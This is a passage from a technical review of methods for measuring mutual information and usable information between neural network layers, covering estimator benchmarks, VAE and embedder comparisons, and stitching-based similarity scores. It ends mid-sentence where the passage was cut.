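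MINDE did better in high dimensions, given enough data. With 100,000 samples of two 64-dimensional Gaussian variables that shared 128 nats, one version estimated about 100 nats. When Foresti and colleagues converted each component to a uniform distribution, the same version estimated only about 50, although the true value was still 128 because the conversion is invertible. A good estimate for one encoding of a layer therefore does not guarantee a good estimate for another.

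They also built datasets from real images by pairing images of the same class. The only information two paired images share is their class, so with ten equally common classes the true mutual information is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. The table shows the errors for raw MNIST digits and for features that a trained network extracted from CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Estimator | MNIST, 784 pixels | CIFAR-10, 16 features | CIFAR-10, 512 features |
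|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| WKL (another neighbour method) | too slow | 2.30 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE, conditional version | 0.51 | 0.12 | unstable |
| MINDE, joint version | unstable | 6.50 | unstable |

WKL's error of 2.30 means it found no information. Most of the other methods did well on the extracted features, but the trained bounds failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 pixels. Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators.

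The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well these methods estimate mutual information between two layers. The paired pictures shared only their class, and the network that extracted the features had already learned to separate the ten classes. Two layers that process the same picture may share information about its class, pose, background and much more, which would put the mutual information in the range where trained bounds fail.

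Abdelaleem and colleagues found that InfoNCE needs more samples when the same amount of shared information is spread over more dimensions. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that always shared 4 bits, and varied how many hidden variables carried those bits. With ten hidden variables, InfoNCE came close to the true value from a few hundred samples, fewer than the number of dimensions. With 100, it recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples. With 500, the estimate stayed far too low. Their theory for Gaussian data suggests that the required sample size grows with the square of the number of hidden variables, divided by the mutual information.

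When the true mutual information was 8 bits, two estimators failed even with ten hidden variables. InfoNCE with batches of 128 stopped at its ceiling of 7 bits, and SMILE gave substantial overestimates as the dataset grew. A version of SMILE that added noise to the critic's internal representations remained accurate.

*InfoBridge* (2025) tested higher values, from 10 to 80, in 20 to 160 dimensions with 100,000 training samples. MINE and InfoNCE failed to capture them. The paper's own method, which is related to MINDE, was the most accurate, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The method also needed far more data than Abdelaleem and colleagues considered. They found that such generative methods become unreliable when there are no more samples than dimensions.

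The true mutual information was finite in all these tests. It can be infinite between deterministic layers without added noise or rounding. An estimator still returns a moderate number for such layers, but that number depends on k, the kernel width, the batch size or how long the critic trained. Good benchmark results therefore don't show that the estimate is accurate for these layers.

### A procedure for comparing two layers

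Given these limits, a comparison is most informative if the researcher treats the estimate as a score under fixed conditions and also scores unrelated and untrained layers under the same conditions.

1. Choose the inputs and the pooling. Avoid near-duplicate inputs, since all of these estimators assume independent samples. A convolutional layer with 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid has 100,352 activations per picture. Averaging each channel over the grid leaves 512, but discards where in the picture each feature occurred.

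2. Decide what makes the mutual information finite. Set the bins, clusters or noise level before looking at any scores, and check their effect on each network's accuracy.

3. Reduce the dimension. Principal components are the usual choice. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, kept three before computing information measures for a network that predicted time series. They had a good reason for this number, because a system with three variables had generated each series. For most layers no such number is known, so it is worth trying several. Principal components favour high-variance directions, as SVCCA does, and Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that compressing two variables separately can remove what they share.

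4. Fix the estimator in advance. Test it on artificial data with known mutual information, using the same number of inputs and dimensions as the real comparison. Include a nonlinear case, since an estimator can do well on Gaussian data alone. KSG is a reasonable choice for about five dimensions per layer, and clustering for coarse comparisons. For a trained bound, Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend starting with InfoNCE and switching if the estimate approaches ln K. They stop training when the estimate on held-out inputs peaks, and report the training estimate from that point.

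5. Normalize the score. With clusters or bins, NMI works as defined earlier. With continuous activations it does not, because continuous entropies can be negative. For layers with noise, Murphy and colleagues replace each entropy with the mutual information between two noisy copies of the same layer, A and A′:

   NMI(A,B) = I(A;B) / √( I(A;A′) · I(B;B′) ).

   If all three estimates have reached the same ceiling, this ratio is 1 whatever the layers share.

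6. Compute a shuffled baseline. Randomly re-pair the inputs and repeat the whole analysis many times, including any clustering, critic training or search for the best pair of layers. Report the baseline next to the score, because the difference alone can rank layers wrongly, as it would have in Schlesinger's full-precision experiment.

7. Compute an untrained-network baseline. Give both architectures random weights and repeat the comparison on the same inputs. Shuffling shows what unrelated activations would score, but two untrained networks still respond to the same pictures. If they score as high as the trained pair, the result says nothing about what training has made similar.

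8. Repeat over seeds and sample sizes. Schlesinger and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of model and dataset in their CKA study and showed the middle half of the results. To check the sample size, Abdelaleem and colleagues split the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and average the estimates for each γ. If the averages lie on a straight line, they extend it to γ = 0, which stands for unlimited data. If the line bends, they report that the estimate failed. On noisy MNIST images that shared only their class, this gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples, compared with a true value of 3.32. A straight line can still mislead if the critic is too simple. If every doubling of the data adds about 0.69 nats, the score is probably just following a ceiling of ln N.

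9. Report the settings. Another researcher needs the inputs, pooling, number of dimensions, noise or bin width, and every setting of the estimator, including k, the kernel width or the batch size. The estimator's ceiling, both baselines and the unit belong next to the score.

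## What have measurements between separately trained models found?

Mutual information has given the clearest comparisons of separately trained models when there was little information to measure, as with single neurons or noisy latent spaces that carry a few bits. Studies of larger deterministic representations have had to limit the estimator or use another measure.

### Matching single neurons

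Comparing one neuron from each network involves only two numbers per input, which avoids most of the estimation problems. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared neurons this way to test whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same features. They trained four copies of a network similar to AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Each copy classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation pictures correctly.

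They recorded every neuron's activations on the validation images, counting each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron. They then correlated each neuron with every neuron in the same layer of another network, and paired neurons across the two networks in two ways. The first gave each neuron its most correlated partner, even if several neurons shared the same one. The second used each partner only once and maximized the total correlation.

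In the first layer, which has 96 channels, the first method found correlations from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Both methods gave most neurons the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one pairing was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six neurons for a group of features, such as human faces, while the other uses five. One-to-one pairing then matches the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated one.

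Since correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, they repeated the matching with mutual information, summing over the joint distribution of the two neurons' activation values. The results were qualitatively the same, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer did not change. Jointly Gaussian neurons would be expected to give this result, because their mutual information rises with the squared correlation. Real neurons are not Gaussian, but when the best pairs have correlations near 1, another pair with a nonlinear relationship is unlikely to displace them.

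We can infer little about whole layers from this result, because neurons can jointly hold information that none of them holds alone. In the picture example, layer A and scrambled layer B share 1 bit, although no neuron in one shares any information with any single neuron in the other. Adding up the information shared by matched pairs can also overestimate what the layers share. If both layers repeat the same on-off feature across ten neurons, the sum over the ten matched pairs is 10 bits, but the layers share only 1.

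Separately trained language models also look more alike when whole layers are compared than when individual neurons are. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet on the same English text. It took each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another layer and averaged these values. The averages were high between layers of the same model and low between layers of different models. Linear CKA, which compares whole layers, showed considerable similarity between models, especially in the lower layers.

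Wu and colleagues also predicted each neuron from a linear combination of all the neurons in another layer. This gave the highest similarities between models, which suggests that a feature carried by one neuron in the first model is often spread over several in the second. Matching neurons one by one would miss such features with any measure, including mutual information, which Wu and colleagues did not use. Li and colleagues similarly concluded that their image networks shared low-dimensional subspaces but used different neurons to span them.

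### Whole layers with 32 possible inputs

A team in a research sprint at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers, wanted to define what it means for two networks to do the same thing internally. They compared whole layers in networks small enough to run on every possible input. Each network took five bits and returned one. Some learned a simple function that returns the first bit, while others learned a complex one that assigns each of the 32 inputs a fixed but randomly chosen bit.

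A network can compute the simple function in many ways, and it can ignore four of the five bits. The random function offers no such shortcut, so the team expected networks trained on it to act as lookup tables and to have more similar layers. They compared two layers by dividing the mutual information by the joint entropy:

R(A,B) = I(A;B) / H(A,B).

This ratio is 1 if each layer determines the other. For layers A and B in the picture example, it is 1/3, lower than the NMI of 0.5, because the denominator counts all the information in the two layers together. It also equals 1 − VI/H(A,B), so it rescales the variation of information to lie between 0 and 1. The team averaged R over all pairs of layers to get a score for two networks.

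The lowest mutual information between a layer and the input was higher for networks trained on the random function than for those trained on the simple one. The final layers of networks trained on the random function also seemed to share somewhat more information with each other. The team expected both differences, but the graphs were messy, and the team could not tell whether they supported the theory. They took the results as evidence against their theory, and perhaps stronger evidence that they had designed the experiment badly.

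Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. Two layers share at least 1 bit if both determine the correct output of the simple function, and 5 bits if both still distinguish all 32 inputs, whatever the networks go on to compute. Where a score falls between 1 and 5 bits therefore depends mostly on how much irrelevant information about the input the layers have kept. Networks trained on the random function may score higher only because they cannot discard as much.

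The scores also depended on the tolerance for treating activations as equal. Activations that mean the same thing are rarely exactly equal, so the team treated two activation vectors as identical if they differed by less than 0.00001 per neuron on average. Outputs of 0.9991 and 0.9987 therefore count as different even if both stand for 1. A looser tolerance would merge them and change the entropies. The rule also doesn't divide activations into clear groups, since x can be close to y and y to z without x being close to z. One team member later wrote that the team had made many such choices more or less at random, and that these choices could greatly affect the information measures.

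The team's own main criticism was that a network did not get its highest score when compared with itself. Suppose a network has three layers. The first two identify each of the eight pictures, and the third holds only colour and shape. R is 1 between layers with the same content and 2/3 between the third layer and either of the others, so the network's score with itself is (5 + 4 × 2/3)/9 ≈ 0.85. It scores 0.89 when compared with a network whose three layers all identify the picture.

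The same thing happens when CKA is averaged over all pairs of layers, as *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) points out. In that study, the language model phi-4 scored only 0.92 against itself. The paper therefore also tries a score that compares each layer only with its best match in the other model and averages the results over the layers of both models, so that identical models score 1. The same change would fix the SERI MATS score, provided the search for the best match is also part of the shuffled baseline.

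### Latent spaces with built-in noise

Murphy and colleagues compared models that already contain noise, which makes the mutual information finite without later rounding. Most were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an input into a few numbers, called latent dimensions, and reconstruct the input from them. A VAE's encoder assigns each input a probability distribution over these numbers, usually a Gaussian, and passes on a random sample from it.

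The noise causes a problem for NMI and VI because part of a representation's entropy is now unrelated to the input. For example, an encoder might have a single on-off unit, U, that reports a picture's colour correctly 90% of the time. If red and blue are equally common, U has 1 bit of entropy but carries only 0.53 bits of information about the picture. Two independent samples for the same picture, U and U′, agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits. The ordinary NMI of this encoder with itself would therefore be 0.32 instead of 1.

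Dividing by the information about the picture would not solve this, since 0.32/0.53 is 0.60. Murphy and colleagues replace the entropy H(U) with I(U;U′), the information that two samples of the same representation share. This gives the NMI formula from the previous section, and the corresponding distance is

VI(U,V) = I(U;U′) + I(V;V′) − 2 I(U;V).

An encoder compared with itself now has an NMI of 1 and a VI of 0. Without noise, U and U′ are always equal, so I(U;U′) equals H(U) and both formulas reduce to the original ones.

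To compute these scores, Murphy and colleagues use the fact that the encoder's distribution for each input, p(u|x), is known exactly. This makes information about the input X much easier to estimate than information between two latent spaces. The noise in the two models is independent, so once the input is fixed, U tells us nothing about V, and I(U;V|X) = 0. We can split the information that X and U together give about V in two ways:

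I(V;X) + I(V;U|X) = I(V;U) + I(V;X|U).

The second term on the left is zero, so I(V;X|U) = I(V;X) − I(V;U). The information that U and V together give about the input is I(X;U,V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V|U). Substituting the first result into this gives

I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) − I(X;U,V).

The amount shared is thus the sum of what each representation holds about the input, minus what they hold together. Applying the formula to two samples of one representation gives I(U;U′) = 2 I(X;U) − I(X;U,U′). For the noisy colour unit, two samples together hold 0.74 bits about the picture, and 0.53 + 0.53 − 0.74 = 0.32, as before. Every term in NMI and VI is now a piece of information about X. For VI, the single-representation terms cancel:

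VI(U,V) = 2 I(X;U,V) − I(X;U,U′) − I(X;V,V′).

Murphy and colleagues estimate each term in one of two ways. The more precise method draws many samples u and averages the logarithm of p(u|x)/p(u), where p(u) is the average of p(u|x) over the whole dataset. The faster method takes N inputs and measures how much their distributions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient

BC(i,j) = ∫ √( p(u|xᵢ) p(u|xⱼ) ) du,

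which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. A lower bound on the information then follows from the table of coefficients:

I(X;U) ≥ −(1/N) Σᵢ log( (1/N) Σⱼ BC(i,j) ).

To treat two representations together, one multiplies their tables entry by entry, as in the matrix-based Rényi method. On an artificial dataset of 64 points, this was about 100 times as fast as sampling and gave very similar results. But for N pictures the bound cannot exceed log N, which is about 10 bits when N is 1,000.

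Murphy and colleagues also used the artificial dataset to compare NMI and VI with other measures. They encoded its 64 points in nine ways and trained a classifier on each encoding to identify the original point. Ranking the pairs of encodings by VI gave much the same order as ranking them by the similarity of the classifiers' predictions. Two of the encodings split the points into two groups in different geometric arrangements. These two were similar according to NMI, VI and a version of CKA that used the Bhattacharyya coefficient as its kernel, but not according to ordinary linear CKA.

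### Information that recurs across VAEs

Murphy and colleagues applied the faster method to single latent dimensions, which usually carry few enough bits to stay below its ceiling. Each ensemble contained 50 models with ten latent dimensions each, trained from different random initial weights. They discarded dimensions that carried less than 0.01 bits of information about the input and computed the NMI between each pair of the remaining dimensions on 1,000 pictures. They then used a clustering algorithm to group dimensions with similar content.

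On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, the result depended on β, the setting that controls how strongly training penalizes information in the latent space. With β = 4, only information about the shape's size recurred consistently in single dimensions. With β = 16, horizontal position, vertical position and size each recurred in their own dimensions across many models. In an ensemble of InfoGAN-CR models, a different type of image generator, some dimensions also consistently encoded the type of shape.

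Comparing InfoGAN-CR models required an extra step because they do not assign each picture a distribution. Murphy and colleagues encoded a picture, generated 256 new pictures from the same latent values with different random inputs, and encoded those. They used a Gaussian with the mean and spread of the resulting values as the original picture's distribution. The InfoGAN-CR scores therefore depend on how the researchers defined the noise, whereas the VAE scores use the noise from the models' training.

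The results for the ensemble trained on Cars3D, a dataset of pictures of cars from different angles, were more surprising. With β = 16, the same seven pieces of information appeared repeatedly, and three of them mixed the camera angle with properties of the car. A test that looks for dimensions corresponding to labelled factors, such as the angle, would have missed this consistency. Two other types of VAE learned recognizable versions of the same seven pieces, with some differences. For example, both encoded the car's colour and window tint separately, while the first type combined them.

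Comparing whole latent spaces required the sampling method, and the result for Cars3D was less interesting. Most models encoded each of the nearly 18,000 pictures as a distribution that hardly overlapped with any other, so their latent spaces contained all of the dataset's roughly 14 bits of information. This made them trivially similar, like deterministic layers that give every input its own activations. Encoder noise prevents this only if it is large enough to make some inputs indistinguishable.

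The models trained on SmallNORB, a dataset of photographs of toys, held at most about 80% of the information needed to identify a picture, which made the comparison informative. Higher values of β greatly reduced the total information in the VAEs, but five VAEs with the same β stayed fairly consistent with each other. By contrast, changing the strength of the training penalty in another type, DIP-VAE-I, hardly changed how much information the models held but strongly affected how much of it they shared.

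Murphy and colleagues also followed VAEs through training on three datasets. Agreement between the models dropped at about the time the total information in their latent spaces rose sharply. The models then came to hold nearly the same information, and this lasted until training ended. On Cars3D, though, agreement at the end can arise simply because both models identify every picture.

NMI becomes very uncertain when the latent spaces hold little information, because it divides by a small number. The new VI no longer always obeys the triangle inequality. The latent spaces tested had only ten dimensions, so the results do not show that the method would work for a layer with thousands of neurons.

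Another of their experiments shows why normalization is necessary. They trained several VAEs to represent a colour wheel in one dimension, which requires cutting the wheel somewhere. They then optimized a two-dimensional representation to be as similar as possible to the ensemble. Maximizing NMI, or a score based on VI, largely recovered the circular arrangement. Maximizing raw mutual information scattered the colours so that none of their distributions overlapped, because a representation that distinguishes every input shares the most information with any other.

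### Predicting one embedding from another

An embedder is a model that turns a text, picture or molecule into a vector for use in other tasks, such as search or classification. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, wanted to rank embedders without labelled data. They reasoned that if embedder V's vectors can be reproduced from embedder U's, U should be at least as useful as V. A classifier given U's vectors can first convert them into V's, so it never has to do worse than a classifier given V's vectors on any classification task.

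Usually the conversion is imperfect. Darrin and colleagues prove that U's lowest possible error rate on any classification task exceeds V's by at most the error of the best conversion from U to V. That error is hard to estimate from data, so they use a quantity called information sufficiency instead:

I_S(U→V) = min_f E[−ln f(V)] − min_M E[−ln M(V|U)].

The first term is the average loss of the best model f of V's vectors alone, and the second is the loss of the best model M that is also given U's vectors. Both models are mixtures of Gaussians. The difference measures how much U helps to predict V. McAllester and Stratos also estimated mutual information by subtracting one model's loss from another's.

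If the two families of models contained the true distributions, information sufficiency would equal I(U;V) whenever that was finite, and would be the same in both directions. With Gaussian mixtures, U may predict V better than V predicts U, so information sufficiency can differ by direction, as usable information can. If the models were unlimited, all embedders that give every text its own vector would count as equally good.

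Each embedder's overall score is the median of its information sufficiency for all the others. An embedder scores highly if it predicts at least half of the others well, so a few unusual ones have little effect on its score. Scoring the study's 34 text embedders takes 1,122 comparisons, because each pair is compared in both directions.

The resulting ranking closely matched the embedders' average performance on 56 language tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Kendall's τ was 0.73, which means that, leaving aside ties, the score put about 86% of pairs of embedders in the correct order. For molecules, Darrin and colleagues computed the scores on 250,000 compounds, compared them with performance on 31 tasks about how the body absorbs, processes and reacts to drugs, and found a rank correlation of 0.94.

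The molecular study included an untrained network as a baseline. Every trained embedder that scored below it also did worse on the drug tasks, and all but one of those that scored above it did better. This makes it unlikely that a network can score well just by preserving its input, although the study included only one untrained network.

The pairwise scores also showed that text embedders built from large language models such as LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma formed one group of similar models, and those based on BERT formed another. Two of the best types of molecular embedder belonged to the same group, although one reads molecules as strings of characters and the other as graphs. Darrin and colleagues caution that the ranking depends on the size and diversity of the pool of embedders. If most of the pool came from one family, an embedder could score well just by resembling that family.

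### A retest with newer embedders

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, later obtained much worse results with Gaussian mixtures. They tested eight text embedders on 11 datasets published too late to be in the embedders' training data. They replaced the Gaussian mixtures with normalizing flows, invertible neural networks that learn to turn a complicated distribution into a simple one and give an exact probability density. They also divided each score by the number of dimensions in the target embedding, since a longer vector has more to predict.

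The table gives rank correlations between the label-free score and actual performance for the four types of task that both studies covered.

| Task | Gaussian mixtures, Darrin and colleagues | Gaussian mixtures, Jiang and colleagues | Flows, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.88 | −0.06 | 0.56 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.83 | −0.06 | 0.70 |
| Search | 0.89 | −0.22 | 0.72 |
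| Clustering | 0.85 | −0.16 | 0.83 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure of Gaussian mixtures to high-dimensional embeddings. Six of their eight embedders produce vectors with at least 3,584 dimensions, where data points are so sparse that distance-based density estimates become unreliable. But the pools also differ in size and variety. Four of the eight embedders are based on the same language model, Mistral-7B, and a few similar models are harder to rank than 34 varied ones. The negative correlations therefore do not show that Darrin and colleagues' original ranking was wrong.

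The results for flows are also less certain than the averages suggest. With only eight embedders, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation reached this level on seven of the 11 datasets but was only 0.43 on three others. Across all datasets, the score ordered 73% of embedder pairs correctly. The full comparison took about 75 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 6 for an older density-based method.

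Jiang and colleagues also calculated a shuffled baseline by randomly re-pairing the texts between embedders. The ranking's average correlation with performance fell to about −0.4. It should have been near zero, because random pairing leaves nothing to predict. The shuffled scores evidently still contained systematic differences between the embedders, perhaps because the flows overfitted some of them more than others. The correct pairing matters to the ranking, but a single score may still include effects unrelated to shared information.

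### Layers of large language models

Some of the text embedders in these studies are large language models, so information sufficiency between them is the closest of these measurements to mutual information between language models. But it uses only the final vector for each text. Recent measurements of information in language models' hidden layers have mostly been made on one model at a time.

*Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the mutual information between every pair of layers within BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. BERT's layers fell into three groups by depth. Mutual information was about 40% higher between layers in the same group than between layers in different groups. RoBERTa and T5 showed a similar pattern, while the estimates for GPT-2 were noisier. In ordinary use, these models compute each layer deterministically from the one before,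 so a lower estimate between two groups may mean that the later layers have lost information, or only that the geometry has changed in a way that affects the estimator.

*Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) compares seven language models by how well one can recover the words of a text from each model's representations. RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT, which use the words on both sides of each position, did best on nearly all datasets. OPT did best among the models that use only preceding words.

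This approach measures what each model keeps about the input, not what two models share, but the formula that Murphy and colleagues use connects the two. Since two models together cannot hold more than the whole input, they share at least

I(X;U) + I(X;V) − H(X).

If two models each keep 90% of the information in the input, they must share at least 80% of it, but if each keeps only half, they may share none. Two models from which the text can be largely recovered therefore have much in common, but this does not show whether they have learned anything similar beyond preserving the text.

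Studies that compare hidden layers between language models tend to use measures other than mutual information. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025), for example, compares layers of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B through their nearest neighbours. Potter and colleagues used CKA to compare all 276 pairs of 23 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including each model with itself. They then had the models play games with each other. In one, a model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and the other guessed the word. Their statistical model predicted about 66% more correct guesses for the most similar pair than for the least similar one. In creative tasks such as writing stories, more similar pairs produced less novel work.

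Ordinary mutual information would have been a poor substitute for CKA in that study. For one comparison, Potter and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through every model and recorded each layer's activations at the last token. At full precision, probably no two passages would produce the same activation vector in any layer, so all 276 pairs of models would have the same mutual information. Their average CKA, by contrast, ranged from 0.11 to 0.92.

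## What changes if only information that a limited decoder can use is counted?

Mutual information counts everything that an unlimited decoder could work out about one layer from another, but a network's later layers and the linear probes that researchers train on activations have limited capacity. Usable information counts only what a predictor from a chosen family can extract. With a suitable family, it stays finite for deterministic layers and researchers can estimate it from realistic samples, but the result depends on the family.

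### Entropy for a limited predictor

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of predictors. Each predictor f gives a probability distribution for a variable Y, either after seeing X, written f[x], or without seeing anything, written f[∅]. The two entropies are the lowest average losses that the family can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = min E[−log f[x](y)]

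H_V(Y|∅) = min E[−log f[∅](y)],

where each minimum runs over the predictors in V. Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement that X brings:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

V must also contain predictors that ignore X. This guarantees that usable information is never negative, and that it is zero if X and Y are independent.

If V contains every possible predictor, the best one uses the true conditional distribution. Both entropies are then Shannon entropies, and usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to the variance in Y that linear regression explains, which is R² times the total variance of Y.

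In the picture example, layer B and its scrambled version each have 1 bit of mutual information with the shape. Let V be logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the units into a probability. It predicts the shape perfectly from the original layer B, so the usable information is 1 bit. In the scrambled version, the shape is the exclusive-or of two units, and logistic regression can do no better than guess, so the usable information is 0.

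A later layer could compute the exclusive-or and store it in one unit. That would raise the usable information about the shape from 0 to 1 bit, although the data processing inequality prevents any computation from raising the mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted coded message. The coded and plain texts have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could break the code, but a reader with limited computation can learn about the plans only from the plain text. They argue that a trained network similarly cannot add to the information the pixels contain about the label, but can make it easier to extract. This also helps with matching layers, because usable information, unlike mutual information, can be higher for a later layer than for an earlier one.

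Usable information also depends on which variable is predicted from which. For the earlier variables u and v = u², mutual information is 0.92 bits in both directions. If V contains quadratic functions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, one of them predicts v exactly from u. But v does not reveal the sign of u, so the best prediction of u from v is always 0, and v provides no usable information about u. Cryptography relies on more extreme cases, in which a function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

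Estimation is easier because one only has to find the best predictor in the family. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, provided the family is not too complex. For linear predictors with bounded weights, and activation vectors no longer than 1, their formula guarantees an error below 0.35 nats from 10,000 inputs with 95% probability, however many neurons the layers have. This guarantee is loose because usable information can't exceed 0.5 nats in that setting. But a million inputs reduce the limit to 0.035 nats, while guaranteed lower bounds on mutual information barely improve with more data.

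Darrin's information sufficiency has the same form, with Gaussian mixtures as the family. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends the idea to datasets. It distinguishes between the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn and what remains unpredictable to that observer.

### When are two representations equivalent?

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, by Almudévar and Ortega, uses these ideas to connect measures of what layers contain with measures of what networks do. It begins with unlimited decoders. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X are equivalent if neither adds information about the input to the other:

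I(X;Z₂|Z₁) = I(X;Z₁|Z₂) = 0.

For deterministic layers, this condition means a VI of 0. Layer B and its scrambled version meet it, but layers A and B don't, because A adds the colour and B adds the size.

Replacing the input X with a task label Y gives the corresponding definition of functional similarity. Layers A and B are equivalent for naming the shape, since each holds the shape and neither can add anything, but they are not equivalent for naming the colour. Equivalence for a detailed task carries over to any coarser one, so two layers that are equivalent for telling dog breeds apart are also equivalent for telling dogs from cats. Identifying the input is the most detailed task, so representations that are equivalent for it are equivalent for every task whose answer depends only on the input. Layers A and B show that equivalence for a coarser task does not guarantee equivalence for identifying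 the input.

Under this definition, all layers that give every input its own pattern are still equivalent. Almudévar and Ortega replace mutual information with usable information in their two practical scores.

### Stitching and the information gap

Stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether one network can use another's activations. A small map, the stitcher, connects the first network up to layer Z₁ to the second network from layer Z₂ onwards. Both networks stay frozen while the stitcher is trained to make the combined network solve the task. If the combined network does as well as the second network did on its own, Z₁ supplied what the second network's later layers needed.

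Let h₂ be those later layers, s a stitcher, and L the average cross-entropy loss on the task. Almudévar and Ortega take as their family h₂ on its own and h₂ preceded by any available stitcher. They show that

I_V(Z₂→Y|Z₁) = max(0, min L(h₂ ∘ s) − L(h₂)),

where the minimum runs over the stitchers. If the second network has a loss of 0.30 nats and the best stitched network has 0.45, then Z₂ holds 0.15 nats of usable information about the label beyond what Z₁ provides. Training a stitcher in the usual way thus estimates this gap.

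However, the gap is weaker than the term "conditional information" suggests, because a predictor in this family can read Z₁ or Z₂ but not combine them. Suppose two classifiers each answer a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Their decisions stitch perfectly in both directions, so both gaps are zero. But as with the noisy colour unit, one decision holds 0.53 bits about the answer and the two together hold 0.74, so each adds 0.21 bits to the other. The paper also claims that, with unlimited stitchers and optimal later layers, perfect stitching in both directions implies zero conditional mutual information, but these classifiers are a counterexample. Perfect stitching shows that two layers hold the same amount of information about the label, but not necessarily the same information.

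Stitching can also succeed in only one direction. A layer can always be stitched into the next layer of its own network, because the network already contains the required map. The reverse may be impossible if the later layer has discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore divide the stitched network's accuracy by the second network's own accuracy, do the same in the other direction, and report the lower ratio.

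### From prediction error to R²

Their second score measures how well one representation can reconstruct the other. It requires a model of the reconstruction errors, for which they choose a Gaussian with the same fixed variance σ² in every direction. If ψ(z₁) is the reconstruction of z₂, the loss is

−log q(z₂|z₁) = ‖z₂ − ψ(z₁)‖² / 2σ² + constant,

so the best map is the one with the smallest mean squared error. Dividing that error by the variance of Z₂ and subtracting the result from 1 gives

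S(Z₁→Z₂) = 1 − min MSE(Z₂, ψ(Z₁)) / Var(Z₂).

This is R², the share of Z₂'s variance that the maps in the family can explain. The overall score is again the lower of the scores in the two directions. An exact reconstruction scores 1, even when the true mutual information is infinite.

The paper's derivation starts from the usable information that the input gives about Z₂ beyond Z₁, then drops a term because the input determines Z₂. For a limited family of decoders, dropping it is valid only if the family can compute the encoder, which linear maps generally cannot do. The score doesn't depend on this step, because R² with linear maps equals the usable information from Z₁ to Z₂ divided by its maximum, by the linear-Gaussian result of Xu and colleagues.

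Allowing more maps can't increase the smallest error, so it can't lower the score, but it can change which pair of layers looks more similar. The table gives R² for the single-unit networks from the four-input example, in which A and B give every input its own value and C merges the inputs into two pairs.

| Direction | Linear maps | Any map |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0 | 1 |
| B → A | 0 | 1 |
| A → C | 0.8 | 1 |
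| C → A | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Whether B or C is the better match for A depends on how much decoding is allowed. C is better with linear maps, which agrees with the CKA result, and B is better with unrestricted maps, which agrees with the mutual information result.

### What 12,459 comparisons found

Almudévar and Ortega tested the framework on 58 image classifiers of 14 architectures, trained on six datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers, never pairing a fully connected network with a convolutional one. Some stitchers could be any affine map (a linear map plus a constant), some could only rotate or reflect, and some could rotate, reflect and multiply everything by one number. In convolutional networks, the stitcher was applied separately at each position.

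Stitching was often asymmetric. The distribution of differences in accuracy ratio between the two directions peaked at zero, but many pairs had large differences, so testing only one direction can mislead. In every pair, reconstruction scores rose from rotation-only maps to maps with scaling, and again to affine maps. This order is mathematically guaranteed, so the result mainly confirms that the fitting worked.

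The researchers trained new output layers on the same frozen networks to classify CIFAR-100 images into the 20 broader groups that its 100 classes form. Functional similarity was almost always higher for the 20 groups than for the 100 classes. The researchers attribute the rare exceptions, all among highly similar pairs, to noise in training the stitchers.

They also compared the reconstruction score, using rotation and scaling, with three standard measures. The values below are the fractions of variance it shares with each measure.

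| Measure | Agreement with the reconstruction score (R²) |
|---|---|
| CKA | 0.937 |
| RSA | 0.912 |
| SVCCA | 0.650 |

They suggest that SVCCA agrees less well because it discards low-variance components that the reconstruction can still use.

These agreements come only from the fully connected networks, which supplied 2,205 of the comparisons. All the models are supervised image classifiers, and none is a Transformer. The totals match a grid that pairs every network with itself, so nearly a quarter of all the comparisons are between layers of a single network. None of the comparisons are between networks of the same design trained from different seeds. Some layers were compared with themselves, which gives a perfect score on every measure and may have raised the correlations.

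### Why CKA tracks this score

A correlation across five fully connected designs does not prove that CKA measures usable information. But the algebra makes a close match unsurprising. For two layers of equal width with centred activation matrices X and Y, the best rotation and scaling give

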